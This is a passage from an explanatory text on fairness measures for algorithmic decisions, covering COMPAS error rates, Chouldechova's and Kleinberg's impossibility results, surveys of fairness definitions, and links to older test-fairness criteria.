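|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
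| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cutoff, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. The lender lost less than a quarter as much profit under equal opportunity as under demographic parity. These figures depend on the assumed costs and on counting a default on any account. At the usual cutoff of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% of new loans went bad. Equal opportunity required a separate cutoff for each race, which Congress had banned for employment tests in 1991.

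Hardt and colleagues acknowledged a deeper limit on measures they call "oblivious", which use only the group, the outcome and the score or decision. Suppose one lender predicts repayment from an applicant's financial history and adds points for race. Another uses only wealth, which in this second case fully determines the chance of repayment but is unequally distributed between the races. Only the first seems to profile people by race. Yet Hardt and colleagues constructed two such cases in which group, outcome and score have exactly the same joint distribution. Independence, separation and sufficiency are all oblivious, so each must produce the same result for both lenders. They concluded that their measure could be used to identify concerns worth investigating but could not prove that a program was fair or unfair.

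### Counterfactual fairness

Telling the two lenders apart requires some knowledge of causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, represented causes by arrows between variables. One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents:

Race (A) → Red car (X) ← Aggressiveness (U) → Accidents (Y)

Aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer can see a car's color but not how aggressively its owner drives, so charging more for red cars overcharges careful drivers of that race.

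A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that we set the person's group to a′ and let the consequences follow. To calculate the right-hand side, one estimates the hidden U from what is known about the person, changes A, and recomputes everything that A affects.

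Suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for the race that likes them and 0 for the other. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. With A = 0, the same driver would have X = 2. A premium based on X alone would fall from 3 to 2, so it is unfair even though the insurer does not use race. A premium based on X − A is 2 in both cases, so it treats the races alike, but the insurer has to use race to calculate it. More generally, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that group membership does not affect, including estimates of hidden ones such as U.

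The answer is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and we can rarely tell from data which diagram is correct. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. If we imagine a Black applicant as white, we have to decide whether the imagined applicant grew up in the same neighbourhood and went to the same school.

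The definition can also seem too strict. In 1973 women applying to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, tended to choose departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. If sex influenced the choice of department, the resulting gap in admissions violates counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women alike. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of the definition that allow some causal paths, but someone has to decide which paths are acceptable.

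Researchers have disagreed about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two are basically equivalent. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves, for a model of Berkeley admissions, that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates if no hidden cause affects both sex and the other variables. The converse is false. Suppose talent does not depend on group, and a college admits the most talented half of group 1 and the least talented half of group 2. The admission rates are equal, yet every applicant would have had the opposite result in the other group. Silva, one of the measure's inventors, makes the same objection in general form in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity,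 one can construct a causal model that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will commit another crime. The dispute that followed brought fairness measures to a much wider public. Northpointe had developed the tool, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. Defendants answer a questionnaire and receive a score from 1 to 10.

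For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in 3.75%. They treated scores above 4 as "higher risk" and looked for a new arrest within two years. A false positive is therefore a person with a higher-risk score who was not arrested again in that period.

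| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

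Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again at about the same rate in both groups. Other critics of ProPublica found the scores calibrated. Chouldechova (2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*) checked the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 or more, but that its error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff.

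ProPublica divided the number of false positives by the number of defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by the number with a higher-risk score. The 805 Black false positives are 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 with a higher-risk score. The 349 white false positives are 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of those with a higher-risk score. The scores therefore favour white defendants by ProPublica's measure and slightly favour Black defendants by Northpointe's. Both calculations are correct, and philosophers later argued about which is the better measure of fairness.

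*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff inconsistently and so kept too many people with new arrests. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%, which changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates. Arrests are also only a stand-in for crimes, and a correction can't fix that. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparisons of either predictive values or error rates may mislead.

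Criminal history does not fully explain the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. If a judge gave everyone with a higher-risk score ten extra months in jail, Black defendants who went on to have no new arrest would serve on average about two months longer than white defendants who did the same.

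### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could not have passed both tests on this population. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains pn positives, so the number of true positives is

TP = TPR × pn.

The positive predictive value is TP / (TP + FP). Rearranging gives the number of false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)n negatives gives the false positive rate:

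FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Rule II has the same positive predictive value (0.8) and true positive rate (0.8) in both groups, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The identity gives

- group 1: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.2
- group 2: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

These are the false positive rates in the opening table. If two groups have equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates but different values of p/(1 − p), their false positive rates must also differ. The only exceptions are procedures that make no false positive errors or find no true positives.

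Chouldechova calls the COMPAS error gaps a direct consequence of applying predictive parity to groups with different base rates. Different base rates do make some gap unavoidable, but they do not determine its size. The factor p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio is 1.9. The rest comes mainly from the difference in true positive rates, 72% against 52%, which Northpointe could in principle have changed by moving the cutoffs.

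Chouldechova worked out what the three possible trade-offs would mean for COMPAS. The first keeps predictive parity and equalises the false positive rates, but the tool would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to have a new arrest, rather than 28%. The second keeps predictive parity and equalises the false negative rates, which leaves a gap in false positive rates, as Rule II does. The third equalises both error rates and lets the positive predictive values differ, which Chouldechova thought preferable in at least some cases. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, their positive predictive value would be about 70% on ProPublica's counts, against 59% for white defendants.

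### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no classification. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. They asked for three things:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score for positives in every group
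- the same average score for negatives in every group

The last two are versions of separation for average scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than addition. If a score is calibrated, 30 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 are positives, and the scores of those 100 people also add up to 30. The same holds at every score, so each group's scores add up to its number of positives. Let y be the average score of positives and x the average score of negatives. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

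(1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If y is less than 1, we can divide again:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

When the average scores match across groups, the left side is the same for both, so p must be the same too. If y equals 1, then x equals 0, and the score predicts perfectly.

Suppose, for example, that the base rates are 0.5 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2, and that positives have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. Negatives must then average 0.4 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 2. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions but doesn't distinguish one person from another. The argument applies equally to scores from a judge, a doctor or a computer.

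### How much room is left

A tool does not have to satisfy the three conditions exactly, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. Their bound is loose, however. If each condition may be off by 1%, the bound allows base rates to differ by about 10 percentage points without requiring nearly perfect prediction. At 5%, it allows a difference of about 32 points, far more than the 12 points in the COMPAS data.

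This doesn't mean that a tool like COMPAS could come within 5% on all three conditions. By the equation above, if calibrated scores averaged 0.6 for positives of both races, negatives would have to average about 0.42 among Black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants. That gap is substantial, but it would shrink if the predictions improved or the base rates moved closer together.

For yes-or-no decisions, allowing a modest difference between groups on one measure can greatly widen the range of values possible on the others. Chouldechova plotted the error rates possible for Black defendants if their positive predictive value could differ from that of white defendants by 5, 10 or 12.5 percentage points. Even at 5 points, the range of possible combinations was large. Wu and colleagues propose minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small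 tolerance of each other, perhaps 5%, rather than equal. This makes a solution easier to find and can improve accuracy. The developer still has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and someone has to justify the size of the tolerance.

Other pairs of measures have conflicts of their own. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, studied demographic parity together with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is

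P(D = 1) = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If the two error rates are the same in both groups but the base rate p differs, selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, meaning the procedure selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. In their example, a bank satisfies both measures by picking 30% of the mortgage applicants who will repay and 30% of those who won't in each of two age groups. For a procedure that does better than chance, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates times TPR − FPR. For Rule I, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is the 18-point difference between its selection rates of 50% and 32%.

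Kusner and colleagues responded to the impossibility results by questioning the choice of outcome to predict. If base rates differ because group membership affects the outcome, for instance through prejudiced employers, they argue that we should instead base decisions on the closest substitute that group membership does not affect. This substitute has equal base rates by construction, so the measures no longer conflict. They still conflict when applied to actual outcomes. Suppose unequal schooling explains the whole difference between the employer's two groups. A counterfactually fair employer that hires 50 people from group 1 would also hire 50 from group 2, where only 20 are qualified today, and would have to train the other 30 or accept that they can't yet do the job.

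## How surveys of machine learning fairness sort the definitions

Machine learning researchers were cataloguing definitions of fairness before the COMPAS dispute made some of them famous. Indrė Žliobaitė's 2015 survey separated tests that only detect discrimination from measures of its size. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, note that the survey's only guidance on choosing a measure concerned the type of variable, such as whether an outcome is a category or a number. Narayanan's 2018 tutorial covered 21 definitions, Verma and Rubin compared about 20 in the same year, and the number kept growing. Later surveys have arranged the measures in several ways, and the arrangement affects which ones readers see as alternatives.

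### One formula, different comparisons

Many of the measures have the same form and differ only in whom they compare. Write Z for whatever an employer may allow for before comparing groups. Mitchell and colleagues call the general form conditional demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Z = z, A = b) for every value z and all groups a and b.

| What Z contains | Resulting measure |
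|---|---|
| Nothing | Demographic parity |
| Features the employer considers legitimate, such as experience | Conditional demographic parity in the usual, narrower sense |
| Everything on record except the group | Roughly, blindness to the group ("fairness through unawareness") |
| The target Y | Equalized odds |

Picking a row means deciding which differences between people can justify hiring them at different rates, which is a moral question. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022), in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape*, place several of these measures on a line from blindness to demographic parity, with the conditional measures in between. They say that someone has to decide on ethical and legal grounds which variables to allow for. Even an obvious candidate, such as credit ratings in bank lending, can pass on old unfairness, for example if men have low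 ratings because earlier lenders charged them more interest and so pushed them into default.

Sufficiency doesn't fit the table because it compares outcomes among people who received the same decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan include it in their three conditions (independence, separation and sufficiency), which most later surveys have adopted. Their great advantage is that they make conflicts between definitions easy to prove. When base rates differ, no two of the three conditions can hold at once unless the predictor is perfect or useless.

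Surveys also list weaker measures under each condition, and the proofs may not apply to those. Suppose the employer in the opening example hires 20 people from each group of 100, and 16 of the 20 are qualified in both cases. Selection rates and positive predictive values are then equal across the groups, although the base rates are 50% and 20%. Someone who saw predictive parity listed under sufficiency might wrongly conclude that it rules out demographic parity. The true positive rates do differ, since the employer hires 80% of the qualified people in group 2 and only 32% of those in group 1.

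### Choices that come before the formula

Mitchell and colleagues sort fairness measures first by the information each one needs. An auditor can check most measures with a list of groups, scores, decisions and outcomes. Measures based on similarity also need a metric, and causal measures need a diagram of what affects what.

They give as much attention to decisions made before anyone calculates a measure. Suppose a court uses a program to decide whom to hold before trial. The program deals only with people the police have arrested, so it can satisfy a measure perfectly among them even if the police arrest one group far more readily than another. The court may also consider only release, bail and detention when a text message reminder or help with childcare would have brought the defendant to court. A parity formula can't show that detention was an acceptable option, even if it shows that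 the court distributes detention evenly.

The usual ways of scoring a predictor involve further assumptions. One is that decisions don't affect each other, though refusing a loan to one member of a family may leave another unable to repay. Another is that the same mistake does the same harm to everyone, so refusing a loan for education counts the same as refusing one for a holiday home. A third is that all decisions happen at once, which leaves out how people change their behaviour in response.

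The catalogue by Mitchell and colleagues starts with "single-threshold fairness", which many others omit. It requires only that people with the same score receive the same decision. If the scores are accurate probabilities of success, this is the rule that Einhorn and Bass proposed for employers in 1971. Mitchell and colleagues don't recommend it or any other measure.

Surveys for people who build models tend to sort differently, by the stage at which an engineer can intervene. A much-cited survey by Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) lists ten definitions briefly and spends more time on sources of bias and on repairs before, during and after training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* describes a similar arrangement in a 2024 survey by Caton and Haas. It also cites a review of 341 studies by Hort and colleagues, who found 212 methods that act during training,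 123 that act before it and 56 that act afterwards. Sorting by stage is useful to a company that has bought a finished model and can't retrain it. The company still has to choose what to aim for, since an adjustment after training can equalise selection rates as easily as error rates.

### Individuals against groups

*Trade-offs*, published in February 2026, reviews methods that try both to treat similar individuals alike and to achieve parity between groups. According to theoretical work it cites, the two aims are incompatible except in trivial cases. It also gives a simple argument for the conflict. Suppose a model's predictions average 0.2 higher for men than for women. The smallest adjustment that equalises the averages is to lower every man's prediction by 0.1 and raise every woman's by 0.1. A man and a woman with the same features, who both had predictions of 0.6, would then have 0.5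 and 0.7.

Castelnovo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of fairness need not conflict. A bank could ignore sex and every variable correlated with it. People with the same features would get the same treatment, and the sexes would get loans at similar rates, although the predictions would be worse. The argument in *Trade-offs* therefore applies to someone who already has a model and wants to preserve its predictions as far as possible. Most companies are in that position, so the conflict is real for them, but it comes from wanting accuracy as well as both kinds of fairness.

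Castelnovo and colleagues measured the loss in predictive performance on 32,561 American census records, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second column below gives the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random lower earner, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Decisions unchanged if recorded sex is switched | Lower selection rate as share of higher |
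|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore sex | 88% | 100% | 33% |
| Also drop 3 of 14 variables, those most correlated with sex | 77% | 100% | 63% |
| Drop 6 of 14 | 73% | 100% | 74% |
| Equalise rates within each marital status | 75% | 89% | 38% |
| Equalise rates overall | 73% | 78% | 84% |

Dropping six variables reduced accuracy as much as imposing parity directly, and came fairly close to the same parity without using anyone's sex. On artificial data in which the target depended heavily on the group, neither method did better than guessing. The switching test is also a weak version of individual fairness, because a model that rejected everyone in a mostly female occupation would pass it.

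### The surveys side by side

Recent surveys mostly combine these principles. The six-page survey *Fairness in machine learning* (De Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, April 2026) sorts 19 definitions by level (group or individual) and then by the three conditions. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) add the practical question of whether a measure can handle more than one sensitive attribute at a time. By their count, only three of 20 do so as defined.

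Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply for a job, and the employer hires every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. Each sex and each race has a selection rate of 50%, but no Black woman gets a job. Castelnovo and colleagues explain that one can treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty.

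| Survey | Year | Definitions | Sorted by | Advice on choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | 2018 | 21 | Political values behind each | No |
| Verma and Rubin | 2018 | About 20 | Statistical, similarity-based or causal | No |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 2018 | About 25 | Information needed | No |
| Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan | From 2018 | 19 | Three independence conditions | No |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | 2020 | 23 | Group or individual, then the three conditions | Yes, a decision diagram |
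| Mehrabi and colleagues | 2021 | 10 | Sources of bias and stage of repair | No |
| Castelnovo and colleagues | 2022 | 9 main ones | Group or individual; statistical or causal | Some, as lists of suitable situations |
| Bian and You | 2025 | 20 | Group, individual or procedural; attributes handled | No, but a call for new measures |
| *Trade-offs* | 2026 | 5 main ones | Group or individual | No, but a review of ways to combine them |
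| De Bodt and colleagues | 2026 | 19 | Level, then the three conditions | No |

The surveys' counts of definitions aren't comparable. Makhlouf and colleagues don't count blindness as a definition, because nobody can tell from a program's decisions alone whether it holds, while de Bodt and colleagues give it its own row. Makhlouf and colleagues do count "total fairness", which requires several of their other definitions at once.

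### Twelve applicants

Verma and Rubin tested their definitions on real loan records, where few applicants have exactly the same features. To check whether gender alone changed a decision, they had to create a copy of every applicant with the gender switched. Makhlouf and colleagues instead used an invented hiring case that a reader can check by hand. In it, a program scores five women and seven men from 0 to 1 and hires everyone who scores at least 0.5. The target Y records whether earlier recruiters hired the person.

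| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by the program | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| True positive rate | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| False positive rate | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Negative predictive value | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| False negatives per false positive | 2 | 2 |

The program fails independence, separation and sufficiency. It meets one of the two requirements of separation (equal false positive rates) and one of the two requirements of sufficiency (equal negative predictive values). It also satisfies treatment equality, which requires the ratio in the bottom row to be equal across groups and belongs to none of the three families.

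On the map drawn by Castelnovo and colleagues, the program also stands out for treating a man and a woman with matching records differently, which none of the figures in the table reveals. Both are 26 and married, with the same education and experience, but the program gave him 0.5 and hired him, and gave her 0.1 and rejected her. It is therefore not blind to sex. Nor is it close to demographic parity, since the women's selection rate is only 70% of the men's. A program might treat the sexes differently to equalise their selection rates, but this one leaves them unequal. Sex is the only recorded difference between the two applicants, so the decision seems to violate even the most permissive causal measure, which excuses every indirect influence of sex through things like education.

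If the employer corrects the mistake and hires her, selection rates become 60% for women and 57% for men, and the true positive rates move closer together, at 67% and 60%. But the women's negative predictive value rises to 1 in 2 while the men's stays at 1 in 3, and the women's ratio of errors falls to 1 while the men's stays at 2. The program now fails two of the three measures it used to satisfy. Nobody would refuse to hire her just to keep satisfying those two, which is a good reason not to treat every catalogued measure as a requirement.

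### Following a decision diagram

Makhlouf and colleagues wrote their survey to explain which measure suits which situation, a question they thought others had neglected. Like the flowchart by Barr and colleagues, their diagram leads from facts about a case to a recommendation. Its 13 criteria include the kind of legal claim, the likely sources of bias and whether the cutoff is fixed. The diagram also marks measures to avoid along each route.

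For the twelve applicants, a user of the diagram first identifies the kind of legal claim. If a rejected applicant alleges that the employer used sex, directly or through a stand-in, the diagram leads to causal measures. If the complaint is about unequal effects, the user next considers whether the employer may be gaming the statistics, for example by choosing men carefully and women at random. If so, the diagram leads to individual measures. Otherwise the route depends on whether a legal standard applies, whether the target is trustworthy and which errors matter most. In the diagram, "precision" means the positive predictive value and "recall" means the true positive rate.

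| User's answers | Recommended measure | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier recruiters' decisions are unreliable | Demographic parity | Fails: 40% and 57% |
| They are reliable, recall matters more, and missing a good applicant is the worse error | Equal opportunity | Fails: 33% and 60% |
| They are reliable, recall matters more, and hiring a bad applicant is the worse error | Equal false positive rates | Holds: 50% and 50% |
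| They are reliable, precision matters more, and hiring a bad applicant is the worse error | Predictive parity | Fails: 50% and 75% |
| They are reliable, precision matters more, and missing a good applicant is the worse error | Equal negative predictive values | Holds: 33% and 33% |

The same program is fair or unfair depending on which mistake the user considers worse, and the diagram doesn't determine which is worse. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that missing a good applicant is the worse mistake in hiring, which leads to equal opportunity. They also use another invented case to show how much this measure can overlook. An employer hires half of the qualified women, half of the qualified men, and 94 of the 95 unqualified men, but rejects the only unqualified woman. Equal opportunity holds. They consider the extra false positives "not very critical" for someone who cares about fairness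 between the sexes, though the rejected woman might object that 94 equally unqualified men were hired.

Whether the target is trustworthy is partly a factual question, since one can investigate whether recruiters were prejudiced. But in the diagram, "historical bias" is also a reason to distrust the data, and Makhlouf and colleagues define this as accurate data that lead to "unwanted and socially unfavorable" outcomes. Their example is that women make up only 5% of chief executives at the largest American companies. A user must therefore decide whether an accurately recorded difference is unjust before answering the question.

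Makhlouf and colleagues' own examples show how easily the same case can be classified differently. In one passage they treat child protection as a case for precision, because a false alarm may take a child from its family. In another they say that a false alarm is less damaging than a missed case, because it results only in a useless intervention. They first treat lending as a case for recall, because deserving applicants should get loans, and later as a case for predictive parity, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Each judgement is defensible, but they lead to different measures. Early on, Makhlouf and colleagues write that checking the criteria doesn't usually require expertise in the field. By the end they warn that the choice between precision and recall is often hard and that the diagram can mislead anyone who follows it mechanically.

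The route through legal standards has a separate problem, because the diagram recommends only demographic parity if such a standard exists. Makhlouf and colleagues say US guidelines make a difference of more than 20% illegal. Castelnovo and colleagues correct this common reading of the four-fifths rule, which is only a rule of thumb. An employer that fails it can still defend its test as job-related, so the measures that use the target are still relevant.

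Castelnovo and colleagues offer lists instead of a diagram. Demographic parity may suit someone who wants to enforce equality regardless of the data, who suspects hidden historical bias throughout the data, or who can't trust the target. Separation may suit someone who has an objective target and accepts differences that reliable data justify. Because several entries openly describe what the user wants, the lists are more candid than the diagram, but they can't help two people who want different things.

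Diagrams and lists are more reliable for ruling measures out than for choosing one. Equal opportunity can't detect an excess of false positives. If prejudiced recruiters produced the target labels, equal error rates measured against those labels are weak evidence of fairness. These warnings follow from the formulas or from facts about the data, so an employer can use them without deciding what it owes applicants.

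### Names that shift from survey to survey

Even a careful survey can make the list of measures look longer or newer than it is. In de Bodt and colleagues' table of 19 rows, equalized odds, conditional procedure accuracy and avoiding disparate mistreatment have separate rows but are the same condition for yes-or-no decisions. The row they credit to Darlington matches Cleary's criterion as Darlington expressed it in 1971. The row above it, "equalized correlation", is Darlington's third definition under another name. Its formula uses covariances, but dividing by the standard deviations gives ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY. Makhlouf and colleagues present "negative predictive parity" as a new definition, though Petersen and Novick described it in 1976 as the converse of Linn's measure.

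Treatment equality has at least three meanings. Mitchell and colleagues, like Makhlouf and colleagues, use the ratio of the number of false negatives to the number of false positives. De Bodt and colleagues describe it the same way in words, but their formula divides the false negative rate by the false positive rate. Under Rule I in the opening example, group 1 has 10 errors of each kind and group 2 has 4 false negatives and 16 false positives. The ratios of numbers are 1 and 0.25, so the employer fails the first version. The employer passes the second because the ratio of rates is 0.2/0.2 = 1 in both groups. Bian and You give treatment equality as another name for equal opportunity, which doesn't involve false positives at all.

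Equal accuracy has caused trouble too. Both de Bodt and colleagues and *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey that connects the measures with philosophy and law, list it under independence. It doesn't belong there, since nobody can tell whether a decision is correct without knowing the target. Rule I is equally accurate in both groups even though its selection rates are 50% and 32%. Makhlouf and colleagues classify it correctly but state that equalized odds always implies it. Write TNR for the true negative rate and p for the base rate. Then

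accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR.

If the true positive rate is 0.9 and the true negative rate is 0.6 in both groups, equalized odds holds. But with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, accuracy is 75% in the first group and 66% in the second. Rule I has equal accuracy in both groups only because its true positive and true negative rates are the same.

Other slips reverse the direction of a measure. *Trade-offs* correctly describes predictive parity in words as equal positive predictive values, but its formula is P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), the true positive rate, instead of P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a). *The Fairness Field Guide* likewise says that predictive parity depends on true positive rates. Mitchell and colleagues swap their loan examples, using people who received loans to illustrate the condition for people who were refused them. Castelnovo and colleagues once write "separation" where they mean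 independence, and Hutchinson and Mitchell once write "sufficiency" where they mean separation. In most of these cases the surrounding text gives the right meaning, but a programmer who copies only the formula will test for the wrong property.

Readers can easily reverse "false positive rate" in the same way, taking it to mean the share of positive decisions that turn out wrong. That share, which Northpointe used against ProPublica, is usually called the false discovery rate.

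The most confusing terms have a moral or legal meaning as well as a formula. In American law, "disparate treatment" means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Castelnovo and colleagues use it in roughly that sense, for different decisions about people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Bian and You define it as the gap between a group's selection rate and the overall rate, which is a version of demographic parity. Removing disparate treatment in their sense may require an employer to set separate cutoffs for men and women, which is disparate treatment in the legal sense.

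## The 2019 comparison of the two histories, and how its warnings have fared

Old measures keep returning under new names partly because computer scientists worked without the testing literature. In 2019 Hutchinson and Mitchell, two researchers at Google, compared the two literatures. They quoted Cole's verdict that the first search for a fair formula had ended in disappointment, and hoped that machine learning could "avoid such a fate". They were therefore also arguing that the two fields are similar enough for one to learn from the other's failure.

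### Questions as features

A test scorer adds up the marks for a person's answers, perhaps giving some questions more weight. A simple model does much the same with facts about a loan applicant, such as income and years in a job. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat a test question as the counterpart of a feature, an answer as the feature's value for one person, and the scoring rule as the model. Both the test and the model produce a score R and a decision D, so a formula written for one applies unchanged to the other.

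The analogy is weaker for the steps that come before a score. Test makers decide what ability they want to measure, write questions that sample it, set the exam conditions and choose a scoring rule. Unfairness can enter at any of these steps. Until 2016, for example, the SAT deducted a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. Some disadvantaged students were more reluctant to guess, so their scores partly reflected caution, which the test was not meant to measure. They could fairly object to this even if the scores predicted college grades equally well for everyone. Lending model builders, however, often include a feature simply because it predicts repayment, with no particular trait in mind. It is then hard to say what the score should reflect, and so whether it reflects the wrong thing for some people.

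### Which old measures have modern counterparts

The correspondences that Hutchinson and Mitchell found vary a good deal in strength.

| Old measure | Modern counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cole | Equal opportunity | Exact |
| Linn | Predictive parity | Exact |
| Cole's measure with its converse | Separation | Exact for yes-or-no decisions |
| Linn's measure with its converse | Sufficiency | Exact for yes-or-no decisions |
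| Guion | Individual fairness | Special case, in which similar people are those equally likely to succeed |
| Einhorn and Bass | Sufficiency | Only for people exactly at the cutoff |
| Cleary; Darlington's definition 1 | Sufficiency | Only with normal distributions |
| Darlington's definition 3 | Separation | Only with normal distributions |
| Darlington's definition 4 | Independence | Only with normal distributions |
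| Thorndike; Darlington's definition 2; Jones | None | |

The condition about normal distributions matters because a correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose everyone in group 1 scores 50, while half of group 2 scores 30 and the other half 70. Both groups average 50, so group and score are uncorrelated, and Darlington's definition 4 is satisfied. But an employer with a cutoff of 60 hires half of group 2 and nobody from group 1, which violates independence.

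Hutchinson and Mitchell require a joint normal distribution for Darlington's definitions. Taken literally, this can never hold for two groups, because an attribute with only two values is not normally distributed. The matches do hold if scores and performance are normally distributed within each group, with the same spreads and the same correlation. Cole's Case B meets this condition, but Case C does not, because the test predicts much better for one group.

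If a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate. This is Thorndike's constant ratio applied to scores, but the ratio for hiring decisions can still differ between groups once the employer sets a cutoff. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.6 and everyone in the other scores 0.3, and these are the true base rates. With a cutoff of 0.5, the employer hires all of the first group and none of the second, so Thorndike's ratio is 1.67 in the first group and 0 in the second.

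The measures also differ in what they judge. Cleary and Darlington asked whether a test was fair, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn asked whether an institution used it fairly. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that Cleary's employer may explain her approach, since a testing company cannot know in advance which colleges will use its test or how many places they will have. They found that machine learning researchers rarely discussed the distinction. A model that its developers made "fair" at a cutoff of 0.5 may be unfair at the cutoff a customer chooses. Calibration does not depend on a cutoff, so a vendor can check it before a sale if the customer's applicants resemble the people in the vendor's data.

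### A family of compromises

Thorndike's measure falls between Cleary's criterion and Darlington's definition 3. Hutchinson and Mitchell turn this into a continuous scale by requiring

ρ_AR = ρ_AY × (ρ_RY)^λ.

Setting λ to −1, 0 or 1 gives Cleary's, Thorndike's and Darlington's formulas, respectively. With the correlations used earlier (0.2 between group and target, 0.5 between score and target), setting λ to ½ requires a correlation of about 0.14 between group and score.

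For yes-or-no decisions, they propose a family with two adjustable numbers, λ₁ and λ₂. A procedure is fair if both of these ratios are equal across groups:

(TP + λ₁FP) / (TP + λ₂FN) and (TN + λ₁FN) / (TN + λ₂FP).

If λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, the ratios are the true positive and true negative rates, so the measure is separation. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the ratios are the reciprocals of the two predictive values, so the measure is sufficiency. If both are 1, the measure is Thorndike's together with its converse.

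One compromise is to set both numbers to ½. Under Rule I in the opening example, group 2 has 16 true positives, 16 false positives, 4 false negatives and 64 true negatives, so its ratios are (16 + 8) / (16 + 2) = 1.33 and (64 + 2) / (64 + 8) = 0.92. In group 1, both ratios are 45/45 = 1. The next table gives both ratios for each case.

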